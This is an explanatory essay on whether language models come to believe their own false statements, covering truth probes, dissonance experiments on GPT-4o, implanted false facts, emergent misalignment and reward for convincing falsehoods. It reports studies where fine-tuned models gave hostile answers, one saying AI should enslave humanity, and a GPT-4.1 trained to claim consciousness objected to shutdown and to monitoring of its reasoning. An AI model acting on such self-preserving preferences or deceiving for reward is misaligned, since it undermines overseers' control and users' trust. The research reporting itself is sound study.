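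Repeating an invention did not make people more likely to give a false answer when they were trying to be honest. Across all three groups, wrong answers were less common for questions people had answered four times (15%) than for those answered once (24%). If repetition were turning stories into memories, the inventors should have made more errors on the questions they had lied about most often. But the experiment measured recall rather than belief, and everyone knew that the experimenter had ordered the lies. Ten days is also a short time to forget inventing something. In the experiment on the camp counsellor's fall, the false memories appeared only at the test eight weeks later.

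## Whether a language model comes to believe what it has just said

The night porter may come to believe that the man in the red jacket was real because each retelling adds to his memory of the story. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also receives its own words again as input, but in different ways.

### How a model's words return to it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Shkolnikov (2026) describes the steps in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. A rule then picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be drawn. The new token is added to the text, and the steps repeat.

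A language model's context is the text it processes to produce its next words, including what it has already written in the conversation. Processing this text does not change the model's parameters, the billions of numbers set during training. A false statement can therefore influence the rest of one conversation but not a new one, unless the software saves notes and inserts them later. Developers can also train the model on its own output, which does change the parameters and can therefore affect every later conversation.

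A false statement can get into a model's context by accident. Suppose a hotel's chatbot has notes in its context about guests who complained of noise in the room above the bar. A guest asks whether the room is quiet, and the model assigns a 90% probability to "no" and 10% to "yes". It will answer yes in about one conversation out of ten. Everything it writes after that depends on a context that includes the false answer, so it may go on to describe the thick walls. Someone who read only the transcript might mistake this for a lie followed by self-deception.

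### What belief can mean for a model

Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so researchers rely on working tests. One is whether the model acts on a claim in related tasks. If a hotel's chatbot has said that the room above the bar is quiet and then recommends it to a couple with a baby, it is acting on the claim as well as stating it. Another test is whether the model stands by the claim when a guest objects that the reviews mention loud music. Researchers can also examine whether the model's internal activity represents the claim as true. A model can pass one of these tests and fail the others. For example, it might defend a claim because it was instructed to, while its internal activity represents the claim as false.

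Asking a model what it believed earlier is a poor test. Shkolnikov illustrates this with a guessing game in which a model has to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE". If researchers run the game many times, always taking the highest-scoring token until they ask for the number, every run reaches that question in the same state. If the answer is then drawn at random, one run may answer 7 and another 3, so the model can't have settled on either number in advance. A chatbot that later says it sincerely thought the room was quiet might be making that up on the spot in the same way.

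### Truth probes

A truth probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity and scores whether the model represents a statement as true or false. At any point in the text, that activity amounts to a long list of numbers, *h*. Researchers give the model many statements that they know to be true or false, record the list for each, and look for a set of weights, *w*, and a constant, *b*, that separate the two groups. The probe's score for a new statement is then:

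1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *w*·*h* is the sum of the numbers in the list, each multiplied by its weight. If that sum plus *b* is 2, the score is 0.88, and the probe classifies the statement as true. If the total is −2, the score is 0.12.

A simpler method is to ask the model whether a statement is true and measure the probability it assigns to each answer. These answers sometimes disagree with probes of the model's internal representations, and the probes tend to be more accurate, which led some researchers to conclude that models lie. Kevin Liu, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Why Do Language Model Outputs Disagree with Internal Representations of Truthfulness?*, found other reasons for the disagreement. In many cases the probe did better because it handled uncertain questions more sensibly, not because it gave more answers that were both confident and correct.

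A probe learns whatever best separates its two groups of examples, which may not be truth. "Paris is the capital of France" is true, but it is also much more likely to appear in text than "Lyon is the capital of France", so a probe trained on such pairs might detect likelihood. Researchers can check for this by testing the probe on true statements that people rarely write and false ones that they often repeat. The check is especially important for a model that has just made a false statement. Once the chatbot has written that the room is quiet, it is more likely to write the same claim again. A probe that detects likelihood would then score the claim as truer, even if the model had not come to believe it in any other sense.

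### GPT-4o's essays about Putin

The best-known experiment on whether a model's own words change its later judgements used the induced-compliance procedure from research on cognitive dissonance. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write essays about Vladimir Putin. One of the researchers, Eddie Harmon-Jones, has defended dissonance theory against the failed replication by 39 laboratories.

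In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 50 essays of about 600 words in favour of Putin, 50 against him and 50 about the normal distribution in statistics. The researchers told it that it could choose which side to take, but that they had enough essays on one side and needed more on the other. They then announced an unrelated task and asked for its "true perceptions", telling it not to base them on the essay. GPT-4o rated Putin from 1 to 7 on his leadership, effect on Russia, economic policies and vision. The researchers asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation so that one answer could not influence the next.

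Compared with essays on statistics, essays in favour of Putin raised the average rating by about one standard deviation, and essays against him lowered it by about as much. The second study, with 150 conversations in each of six groups, varied whether GPT-4o appeared to have a choice. In the groups without a choice, GPT-4o was told it "must" write for or against Putin, with added lines such as "I insist you write a positive essay". The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall average.

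| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| In favour of Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| On the normal distribution | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between for and against | 1.76 | 2.32 |

Apparent choice widened the gap by 0.56 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.39 to 0.74), or about a third, so most of the gap existed without it.

It is misleading to call these effects enormous by the standards of research on people, as Lehr and colleagues do. A shift of a given size covers more standard deviations when answers vary less, and repeated runs of the same model tend to give similar answers, whereas people hold very different opinions of Putin. In a pilot study about the Egyptian president, Abdel Fattah El-Sisi, all 15 runs in one group rated him exactly 5 out of 7. Shifts in points on the rating scale are easier to interpret, and they were large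 for a model that had just been told to ignore its essay. According to Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?*, GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher after choosing to write in his favour than after choosing to write against him, and his effect on Russia two points higher.

To test whether GPT-4o simply wrote better essays when it had a choice, the researchers had another model, Claude 3.5, rate all 600 essays about Putin on how clear and favourable they were and how satisfying a like-minded reader would find them. Controlling for these ratings reduced the effect of choice only from 0.56 to 0.53. The researchers had also wanted ratings of persuasiveness, but Claude would not rate any essay in favour of Putin as persuasive, so this check is incomplete.

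The effect of choice was less consistent in the pilot studies. Two of the first three showed it clearly, but the third did not, and a small fourth study, on the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, found no significant effect. The researchers then had GPT-4o confirm, before it gave its ratings, that it had or had not chosen freely, and found an effect in four of five more pilots. Ratings of Putin's leadership style never clearly showed the effect, even with this stronger procedure. The second main study, which varied choice, was much larger than the pilots and registered in advance, so it deserves more weight, but the pilots suggest that the effect depends on the question and the wording.

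GPT-4o was not lying in these studies, because it had openly been asked to write one-sided essays. It also did not start with a firm view that the essays contradicted. In the first pilot, after writing an unrelated essay, it rated Putin's leadership almost exactly 4 on average, the middle of the scale.

### The dispute over context

A model that has just written 600 words in praise of someone is more likely to keep praising them, since its next words depend on the text so far. Lehr and colleagues accept that this may explain the shift when GPT-4o was given no choice. But they argue that it can't explain why apparent choice made the shift larger, and they conclude that GPT-4o has something that works like a human sense of self. They don't claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort.

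Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, replied that everything a model writes depends on its context, including its response to a sentence about choice. Trivial changes to a prompt's format can also greatly alter a model's answers, and nobody attributes those effects to a sense of self.

They also repeated the first study three times, varying whether GPT-4o wrote the essay or the user supplied it. In every version, the ratings moved toward the essay's position. So an essay can affect a model's judgement even if the model didn't write it.

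This is a good objection to treating the basic shift as dissonance, but it does not explain the effect of choice, because Cummins and colleagues did not vary choice. A supplied essay might also work differently from one the model wrote. GPT-4o may infer from a user's essay praising Putin that the user admires him, and adjust its ratings to agree. Lehr and colleagues had noticed that the model rated Putin more highly after a user called him underrated.

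In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) rejected the charge that they had treated GPT-4o as a person, and presented new data that they said invalidated their critics' evidence. The most useful experiment would keep the essay the same, word for word, and vary only who had supposedly written it and whether the writer had a choice. If choice increased the shift only when the essay was presented as GPT-4o's own, the model's treatment of itself as the author would matter. If choice mattered just as much when the essay was attributed to a student called Anna, GPT-4o would be responding to a description of free choice, regardless of who made the choice. Researchers would also need to phrase the instructions in several ways, because "I insist" differs from "you can freely choose" in tone as well as meaning.

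Even the first result would not require a sense of self. A model that has learned from human writing could use an essay and the reasons for writing it to infer the author's attitude, then continue as that author would. Daryl Bem's onlookers made a similar inference about the students who praised the dull task. The model may also have learned the textbook account of dissonance. Free choice made almost no difference to the students in the large replication, so in this respect GPT-4o fit the textbook account better than they did.

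Cummins and colleagues go further and argue that a model doesn't meaningfully distinguish its own text from the user's. They are right in the sense that if someone pastes an essay GPT-4o once wrote into GPT-4o's side of an otherwise identical conversation, the model is in the same state as if it had just written the essay. But a model can sometimes detect when supplied words fit badly with what it was about to write.

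In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether the company's Claude models could recognize words they had not intended to say. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into Claude's answer, such as "bread" in response to a sentence about a painting, and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude tended to say the word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, but first added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity at an earlier point in the text. Claude now accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, not only on whether the word looked out of place. This suggests that some models can tell when someone else has inserted words into their answers, though accepting a word as one's own is not the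 same as believing a claim.

Models do not always shift towards what they have said. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 play invented participants in simulations of classic experiments, including the one in which students lied about a boring task. Without extra reasoning steps, Gemma 2 showed no change of attitude in any of the simulations. Its attitudes changed only when the researchers made it follow steps based on a particular theory, such as listing its attitudes, looking for conflicts and choosing how to resolve them. The researchers adjusted the simulations by hand until the expected effects appeared reliably, so those effects are weak evidence about how models behave on their own. The lack of change without the extra steps is more informative, although a model playing a character may respond differently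 from one that answers as itself.

### False facts in the prompt

Lehr and colleagues measured only ratings of a politician, which have no correct answer. Sutradhar and Roger used plainly false claims and applied all three tests of belief in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (2026). They worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, and placed each false fact in a marked slot at the start of the model's context.

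One of the researchers' false facts was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They tested whether the model would act on it by asking for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital that allowed for the altitude, or by asking it to estimate the city's height above sea level. They tested whether it would keep asserting a false fact by telling it twice that reliable sources disagreed. They counted the model as believing a fact only if it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt, because a model that begins its answer with "the provided facts state" is attributing the claim to someone else.

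By this measure, the ordinary model rarely believed what the prompt told it, with a rate of 9% on simple questions. It sometimes went along with a false claim, but it then almost always named the prompt as the source, much as a person can say "according to the brochure, the room is quiet" without vouching for it.

The researchers also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model, this time without a truth probe. They translated activity midway through the model into the words it points towards, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. In the ordinary model, these words came up much more when the prompt contained a false statement than when it didn't.

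The ordinary model rarely wrote answers that treated a false claim as true, so for this measurement the researchers replaced its answers with ones written by a specially trained version. The signs of falsity appeared even though these answers asserted the claim. This is some evidence that having a false statement in its context does not by itself make a model represent the statement as true.

The special training was fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on chosen examples. The examples were invented news articles, textbook passages and other documents that took a false fact for granted, each preceded by that fact in the marked slot. When tested on false facts that were not in the training examples, the model believed 65% of them on simple questions after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. It also invented supporting details and dismissed the truth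 as outdated. Signs of falsity fell to about the level for true facts.

The trained model gave up false facts more easily when challenged than models trained on one particular false fact. To stop it from mentioning the prompt, Sutradhar and Roger added a second stage of training that rewarded it for acting on a fact without naming the source. This improved its results on some tests, but they admit that it may only have taught the model to hide the source. A larger, 27-billion-parameter model, trained using the first stage's method, went along with about 90% of false facts but did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

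The internal evidence is harder to dismiss, but an absence of words such as "false" does not show that the model represents a fact as true. The trained model also showed weaker signs of falsity than the ordinary model for false statements outside the marked slot, so the training may have reduced its response to falsehood in general.

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the false facts. A chatbot that has just told a guest that the room is quiet has its own statement in its context, along with whatever led it to say so. It might give its own words more or less weight than someone else's, and only a test that compares the two directly would show which. The results for the ordinary model at least count against the idea that a model believes whatever its context contains.

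### Lies that a prompt may make sincere

Some prompts may change what a model believes. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, point out that researchers often establish what a model believes in one context and assume it believes the same in another. If the model contradicts itself in the second context, the researchers call that a lie. But the second prompt may have changed its belief, in which case the statement is sincere.

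In the researchers' example, a prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen. Gemini kept giving its name as Qwen under ordinary questioning, and changed its answer only when given convincing contrary evidence or unusually forceful prompts. The researchers doubt that it was only obeying an instruction to stay in character, because telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

Gemini responded differently to more theatrical prompts. In one, it played a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the US president asked whether they were still safe after a reported breach. Gemini assured him that they were, in an answer written like a scene from a novel, with descriptions of the agent's posture and voice. When the researchers used prompts from the same collection and then told Gemini it could stop role-playing, it almost always identified itself as Google's model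 again. Other researchers have found that prompted role-play barely changes a model's internal representation of truth.

The only evidence that Gemini believed it was Qwen is what it wrote, which is weaker than a combination of behaviour and internal readings would be. The interpretation is still plausible, because a model has few ways of checking its own name and the companies that write such prompts usually describe it correctly. Someone who woke in hospital with no memory would also tend to believe the name on their wristband. The claim that New York is in the Himalayas, by contrast, conflicts with many things a model has learned.

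Whether a hotel's chatbot is lying depends partly on what its context contains. If the manager writes in the prompt that the room above the bar is quiet, and nothing else in the context suggests otherwise, the chatbot may be passing on a falsehood in good faith, and the manager is the liar. If the context also contains guests' complaints about noise, researchers would need to test what the model represents as true in that conversation before and after it tells a guest that the room is quiet.

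## Training a language model on its own false statements

A hotel chatbot's false answer can outlast the conversation if the hotel fine-tunes the model on it. If the hotel saves the answer without the instruction that led to it, the model trains on a falsehood with nothing to explain it. This is a little like a porter who remembers a man in a red jacket but forgets that he invented him.

### What a fine-tuning step changes

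Suppose a hotel chain has trained its chatbot on years of guest reviews. When someone asks whether the room above the bar is quiet, the model gives "yes" a probability of 10%, even with no reviews in its context. The manager instructs the model to say yes, then fine-tunes it on those answers with the instruction removed.

For each token of a training answer, the software takes the probability *p* that the model gave that token, given the text before it. The loss, which is the number that training reduces, is:

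−ln *p*

When the model gives "yes" a probability of 10%, the loss is 2.30. The software works out whether a slight increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. When the probability reaches 90%, the loss is 0.11. Developers usually count the loss only on the answer, not on the prompt, as Sutradhar and Roger did when they trained a model on documents about false facts. The calculation uses only the probabilities of the trained words, so whether the room is really quiet doesn't affect it.

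Training can therefore succeed in two ways. The model may answer "yes" when asked whether the room is quiet while its internal activity still represents the room as noisy. Or the representation may change too, so that the model also recommends the room to light sleepers. Both versions can give "yes" the same probability, so the loss on the training answers doesn't show which one training produced.

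Whether training changes only what the model says or also how it represents the room probably depends on the training text. If every example is the same question with the same answer, a small change in how the model answers that question is enough. If the examples include advice to parents with babies, replies to complaints and descriptions of the thick walls, a single change in how the model represents the room would make all of them more likely.

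### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow set of bad examples can also change unrelated behaviour. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a summary in Japanese, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. One such answer was that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment.

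Training on insecure code does not seem to cause broad misalignment by itself. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the misalignment largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The model seems to pick up the difference between an untrustworthy programmer who slips flaws into a customer's software and one who writes them for a class.

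*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* also reports that part of the cause is present before fine-tuning, as a set of directions in the model's internal activity that resemble a character. Removing these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had never had the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Other researchers put more weight on the intent implied by the training data or on the training process itself. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the question as still open and warns that changing the judge or its scoring threshold can substantially change the measured rate for the same answers.

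### Training on increasingly wrong answers

Few developers would deliberately train a chatbot on sabotaged code, but many might train one on harmless statements that happen to be false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested whether this could also cause emergent misalignment, and whether it matters that the model disbelieves the statements.

The researchers worked mainly with Qwen3.6-27B, a model from Alibaba, and used questions about school mathematics, trivia, cooking and the rules of sports. They told the model to give a confident wrong answer to each question, then to rewrite the answer three times, making it more wrong each time. Another model rated every version for wrongness from 1 to 10, and the researchers sorted the answers into five levels. In one example, from a smaller model, the mildest wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the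 worst has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

The researchers removed the instruction and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each level of wrongness, along with control copies on correct answers. In mathematics, training on the mildest errors led to misaligned answers on 4% of unrelated questions, and training on the worst errors led to misaligned answers on more than 60%. The other subjects showed the same tendency. The lower the probability the original model had assigned to the training answers, the more misaligned the fine-tuned copy became, with correlations above 0.8 on the questions that Betley and colleagues had used. Each subject had only five levels, so those correlations are less precise than they look. The two other models the researchers trained showed the same general pattern.

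The copies' scores on general knowledge tests mostly held up and didn't track how wrong their answers were, so the copies hadn't simply become less capable. Their answers to new questions in the same subject were about as wrong as those they had trained on. But when the researchers offered six possible answers, one true and five false, the copies still gave the true one the highest probability.

As the training answers became more wrong, a truth probe became worse at distinguishing true answers from false ones of the kind the model had trained on. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues call the disagreement among the model's written answers, its multiple-choice answers and the probe "internal inconsistency", and suspect that it causes the misalignment.

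The inconsistency increased along with misalignment, but so did the absurdity of the answers. Someone who says the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid might be confused, whereas someone who says it is floating in the Gulf of Mexico is joking or being deliberately unhelpful. A model that learns to write like the second speaker may pick up other traits that go with deliberate unhelpfulness, whether or not it has any conflict over the facts. The researchers found signs of such a change when they measured internal patterns that go with eight character traits. The largest shifts were towards dishonesty, overconfidence and a willingness to manipulate people.

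### One false fact at a time

In their second set of experiments, the researchers changed only one fact at a time. They selected 12 facts that the original model clearly represented as true, such as Britain's vote to leave the European Union. For each fact, they had the model answer 120 questions as if the opposite were true. Some questions were about the fact itself, while others only depended on it, such as whether a London phone plan with EU roaming would work in Paris.

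The model wrote these false answers under one of two kinds of instruction. The first told it to give incorrect answers based on the false claim and never to admit that the claim was false. The second described a world in which the claim was true, including its consequences, and told the model that it knew this was the case. Again, the researchers removed the instructions before training, so each copy of the model trained only on questions and false answers.

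They then measured how much of the original belief was left, which they call the surviving belief in the true fact:

(average probe score of the true statements − average probe score of the false ones) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. In an invented example, the true statements average 1.5, the false ones average 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, so the surviving belief is 1.25. A result below zero means that the probe now scores the false version as truer than the real one.

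Every copy trained on the first kind of answer asserted its false fact, but some kept much more of the original belief than others. Those that kept more were also more misaligned. The correlation was 0.96 on Betley and colleagues' questions and 0.77 on a set associated with the UK AI Security Institute. The 0.96 excludes the copy trained on the Pluto fact, which was more misaligned than its surviving belief predicted. Because there were so few facts, the true correlation on the second set could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9.

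Most copies trained on the second kind of answer, from the coherent alternative world, ended with a surviving belief below zero. These copies were also less misaligned on 11 of the 12 facts. The gap was wide for some facts, such as which ocean is the largest, and close to zero for others.

This comparison is better evidence than the correlations because it holds the fact constant, but it still changes more than belief. The first instruction told the model to answer incorrectly, and the answers may carry traces of that even without the instruction. A simple word-counting classifier told the two kinds of answer apart 89% of the time, but only 60% of the time on a fact it had not trained on. Answers given under the first instruction also scored higher on an internal measure of sycophancy for all seven facts checked. When two copies of the model had the same surviving belief, the one trained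 on the coherent story tended to be less misaligned, so surviving belief can't be the whole explanation.

The two sets of experiments are also hard to reconcile from the probe results alone. When the model was trained on increasingly wrong answers, misalignment rose as the probe became less able to distinguish true from false, but when it was trained on single facts, misalignment rose where the probe still distinguished them well. The multiple-choice results suggest that the model retained the truth in the first set, which would make the two sets consistent. But then the probe was a poor measure of belief in the first set, and it is the main measure of belief in the second. Training on thousands of unrelated absurdities may blur whatever the probe detects without giving the model anything definite to believe instead.

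In a cleaner experiment, researchers would first use a different kind of training to make one copy of the model believe the false fact, then fine-tune that copy and an unaltered copy on the same instructed answers. If the copy that already believed the fact became less misaligned than the other, the wording of the answers could not be the reason.

Arendt preferred a cold-blooded liar, who still knows the truth, to one who believes the lie. If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, a model that still represents the truth may behave worse on unrelated matters than one that no longer does. Arendt's reason still applies, though, because a model that represents the truth is presumably easier to correct.

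The finding matters even to developers who never train a model on anything false. Suppose the hotel soundproofs the room above the bar and fine-tunes its chatbot to say the room is quiet. The update is true, but it contradicts what the model learned from years of complaints, just as a lie would. Checking the training text would not help much, because two automatic filters flagged at most about 2% of the answers in any of the false-fact datasets, though they flagged at least 76% of those in datasets of dangerous medical and financial advice.

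### How deeply a model can believe an implanted fact

The coherent story may have worked better for the same reason that true details make a caterer's excuse more convincing. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined this kind of training more closely in *Believe It or Not*. They tested belief by examining a model's actions, its resistance to challenge and its internal activity, and Sutradhar and Roger later adopted these three tests.

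The researchers tested 24 false facts, most of them on Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each fact, they compared three methods of getting the model to believe it. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second directly edited the parameters associated with the fact. The third, synthetic document fine-tuning, trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

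One of the false facts was that cakes bake best at 450 degrees Fahrenheit, when the usual temperature is 350. A model trained on the documents used 450 degrees when writing software for an oven, and allowed for the extra heat when estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. The prompted model did nearly as well on such tasks, but it often gave up the claim when challenged, while the model trained on the documents usually defended it. The researchers challenged the models by telling each one that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns.

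Giving a model more time to think did not help it recover the truth. In one case, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B recalled that 350 degrees was the common advice but still settled on 450. In the cases the researchers examined, a model that reached a conclusion early in its reasoning seldom reversed it later.

False claims that conflict with much other knowledge were harder to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Kunda described a similar limit in people, who can believe what they want only if they can make a reasonable case for it. The hotel's chatbot could probably come to represent one room as quiet, but would have more trouble with the idea that sound does not travel through floors.

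Slocum and colleagues first applied an ordinary truth probe to the models' internal activity. With both the documents and the prompts, the probe classified most implanted facts as true and the original facts as false. They then trained stricter probes to detect any difference between implanted falsehoods and truths. These probes identified most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's training data ended. The researchers point out that a detectable difference need not mean disbelief. For instance, the probes may have detected that the invented documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages did.

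Training a model on documents about one false fact may also make it less reliable about other facts. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained this way became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as "orrenite", which sounds like a mineral. If a probe then scores the implanted fact as true, part of the reason may be that the model has become more likely to accept many kinds of claims.

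### Playing a character and changing its mind

A model can also assert a falsehood because it is speaking as someone who believed it. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studies models playing ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. The researchers wanted to know whether a model that says, as Darwin, that light waves travel through an invisible ether comes to represent that claim as true.

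The researchers tried several ways of giving the model a character. A system prompt or a list of biographical details in the context could make the model speak as Darwin, but changed its representation of truth very little. Simple fine-tuning on 300 answers in Darwin's voice did not change it much more. A more thorough method, called character training, starts from a written description of the character's outlook. It trains the model to prefer answers in character to its own usual ones, then trains it further on descriptions of itself as that character. For comparison, they also made a model with emergent misalignment by training it on bad medical advice.

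They put the probe's scores on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. They also had each model assert a false claim, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. In a separate test, they asked the models questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3.

| Training | Shift in truth score | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
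|---|---|---|---|
| Simple fine-tuning on a character's answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After simple fine-tuning, the model often withdrew Darwin's claim while still talking like Darwin. It maintained 65% of statements that were both true and accepted in the character's time, so it wasn't just withdrawing everything that was challenged. Character training had a deeper effect, making the model 37.5 percentage points more likely than the original model to deny modern truths that the character would have rejected.

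The bottom row of the table is harder to compare with the others because its shift of 0.28 is for false claims about historical evils, such as denials of atrocities, while its 56% covers 13 kinds of statement. For some of these kinds, the probe's reading hardly changed even though the model readily defended the claims. The misaligned model also stood by ordinary truths less often (35%) than harmful falsehoods, which looks more like a preference for harmful claims than a firm belief in whatever it says.

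The sizes of the shifts are uncertain too. A model processes text in successive layers, and the measured shift depends on which layer is probed. After character training, the shift relative to similar falsehoods that the character would have rejected was 0.12 at one layer and 0.20 at a deeper one. In a separate check, a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat text at the shallower layer. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that their probes may detect likelihood or coherence rather than belief. A claim's probe score did correlate with whether the model would defend the claim, but only weakly (0.21).

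These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, who found that a prompt could reverse a truth probe's output. The two teams presented statements to the model differently, but Sturgeon and colleagues say that using the other team's method did not significantly change their results. The difference more likely comes from the content of the prompts. Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued that a claim was true, which might change how the model judges the claim, while Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts only assigned the model a role.

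Most of the training texts in this study came from other models, so it shows what can happen when a model trains on assertions it would otherwise reject, but it doesn't isolate the effect of training on the model's own statements. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained a model on its own answers, but they had no comparison group trained on answers from another source.

### Training a model to claim consciousness

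One study offers such a comparison, although it is unclear whether its training statements were false. In *Consciousness Cluster*, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which normally denies being conscious, on 600 short examples in which it said that it was conscious and had feelings. The examples still identified it as an AI, and they did not mention the 20 subjects the researchers later tested it on, such as being shut down or having people monitor its reasoning.

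The fine-tuned model sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down, objected to having its reasoning monitored and said that it deserved moral consideration. When a simulated colleague asked it to contribute to a plan for monitoring AI systems, it sometimes added clauses to protect the systems' privacy. It remained helpful, and acted on these preferences only when invited to. Control models that learned to say they were not conscious, or that they were running on a toaster, did not change in this way. Two other models, from Alibaba and DeepSeek, shifted in the same direction as GPT-4.1, but less.

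Readers of the study asked whether the effect arose because the training answers didn't sound like GPT-4.1. One of the researchers then retrained the model on answers it had written itself, and the effect became stronger. These answers were also longer and said more about consciousness, which the researcher thought was a more likely reason for the increase than the model having written them.

The simplest explanation for the new preferences is that the model was playing a part. When a prompt told the original GPT-4.1 to act as if it were conscious, it expressed generally the same preferences, but much more strongly. One reader also asked the original model how good or bad various things would be for a conscious AI, without suggesting that it was one. Its ratings correlated at 0.77 with the preferences in the study. This quick test took only one answer per question, but it indicates that GPT-4.1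 already had views about how people should treat a conscious AI.

The evidence also fits a model that has changed what it represents about itself. If GPT-4.1 already held that nobody should delete a conscious AI, and then came to represent itself as conscious, it would object to being deleted. It would draw on the same opinions if it were only playing a role, so tracing their origin can't settle which explanation is right. In Sturgeon and colleagues' experiments, 300 examples were enough to change how a model spoke but hardly changed its representation of truth, and 600 short answers may not do much more. That gives some reason to favour the role-play explanation. A stronger test would be to challenge the model's claim to be conscious and see whether it backed down as easily as the model that played Darwin.

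Even if the model's representation had changed, this might not be a case of believing a falsehood. The researchers took no position on whether language models are conscious. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) argues that models usually deny being conscious because of their training, and that companies have taught them to misreport their own states. If so, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to claim consciousness replaced one trained answer with another, and nobody knows which is correct.

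### Model collapse

A separate problem, called model collapse, can arise when models train on model-written text, even if nobody has told them to say anything false. According to *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), Shumailov and colleagues first formalised it, and researchers still have no agreed definition. *Context Collapse* (2026) lists several definitions, ranging from any loss of performance compared with training on real data to the near-complete loss of variety. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), common patterns usually become more common with each round of training, rare ones fade, and the text becomes less varied.

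Chance alone can make a model trained on another model's output lose rare claims. Suppose that 1% of a hotel's reviews mention a secret garden behind the kitchen. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 100 new reviews. The probability that none of them mentions the garden is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. If none does, a second model trained only on those reviews may never mention the garden. This can happen whether or not the garden exists, so collapse can remove a rare error as easily as a rare truth.

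Keeping the original reviews can keep the garden from disappearing. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) explains that, in theory, variety inevitably collapses when model-made text replaces all the real data in each round, but can remain stable when developers add the model-made text to the real data.

Collapse could still make a falsehood more common. If a chatbot gives "quiet" a probability of 60% and "noisy" 40%, and the software always picks the likelier answer, the chatbot will call the room quiet in every saved conversation. A model trained on those conversations will give "quiet" a higher probability, even though nobody instructed the chatbot to lie. By contrast, the models in Villegas-Suarez and colleagues' experiments changed after a single round of training, and still preferred the true answer when given a list of options that included it.

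## Rewarding a language model for convincing answers

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues decided in advance which false answers their models would train on. A developer can also train a model to give false answers without choosing any, by rewarding answers that people like or believe. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question and a grader scores them. The software then adjusts the parameters so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. The grader can be a person, a program or another model. Good behaviour is hard to write down as a formula, so developers often collect people's choices between answers and train a second model to predict them. They use its predictions as scores, while keeping the first model close to its original version, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Whether an answer is true affects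 its score only if the grader can tell.

Suppose a hotel's chatbot tells nine guests out of ten that the room above the bar is noisy, and tells the tenth that it is quiet. Guests give the honest answer 5 points and the false one 8. Training makes the false answer more likely because it scores above the average of 5.3, even though nobody told the chatbot to lie. If guests give the false answer no points when they catch it, it still scores higher on average than the honest one as long as they catch it less than 37.5% of the time.

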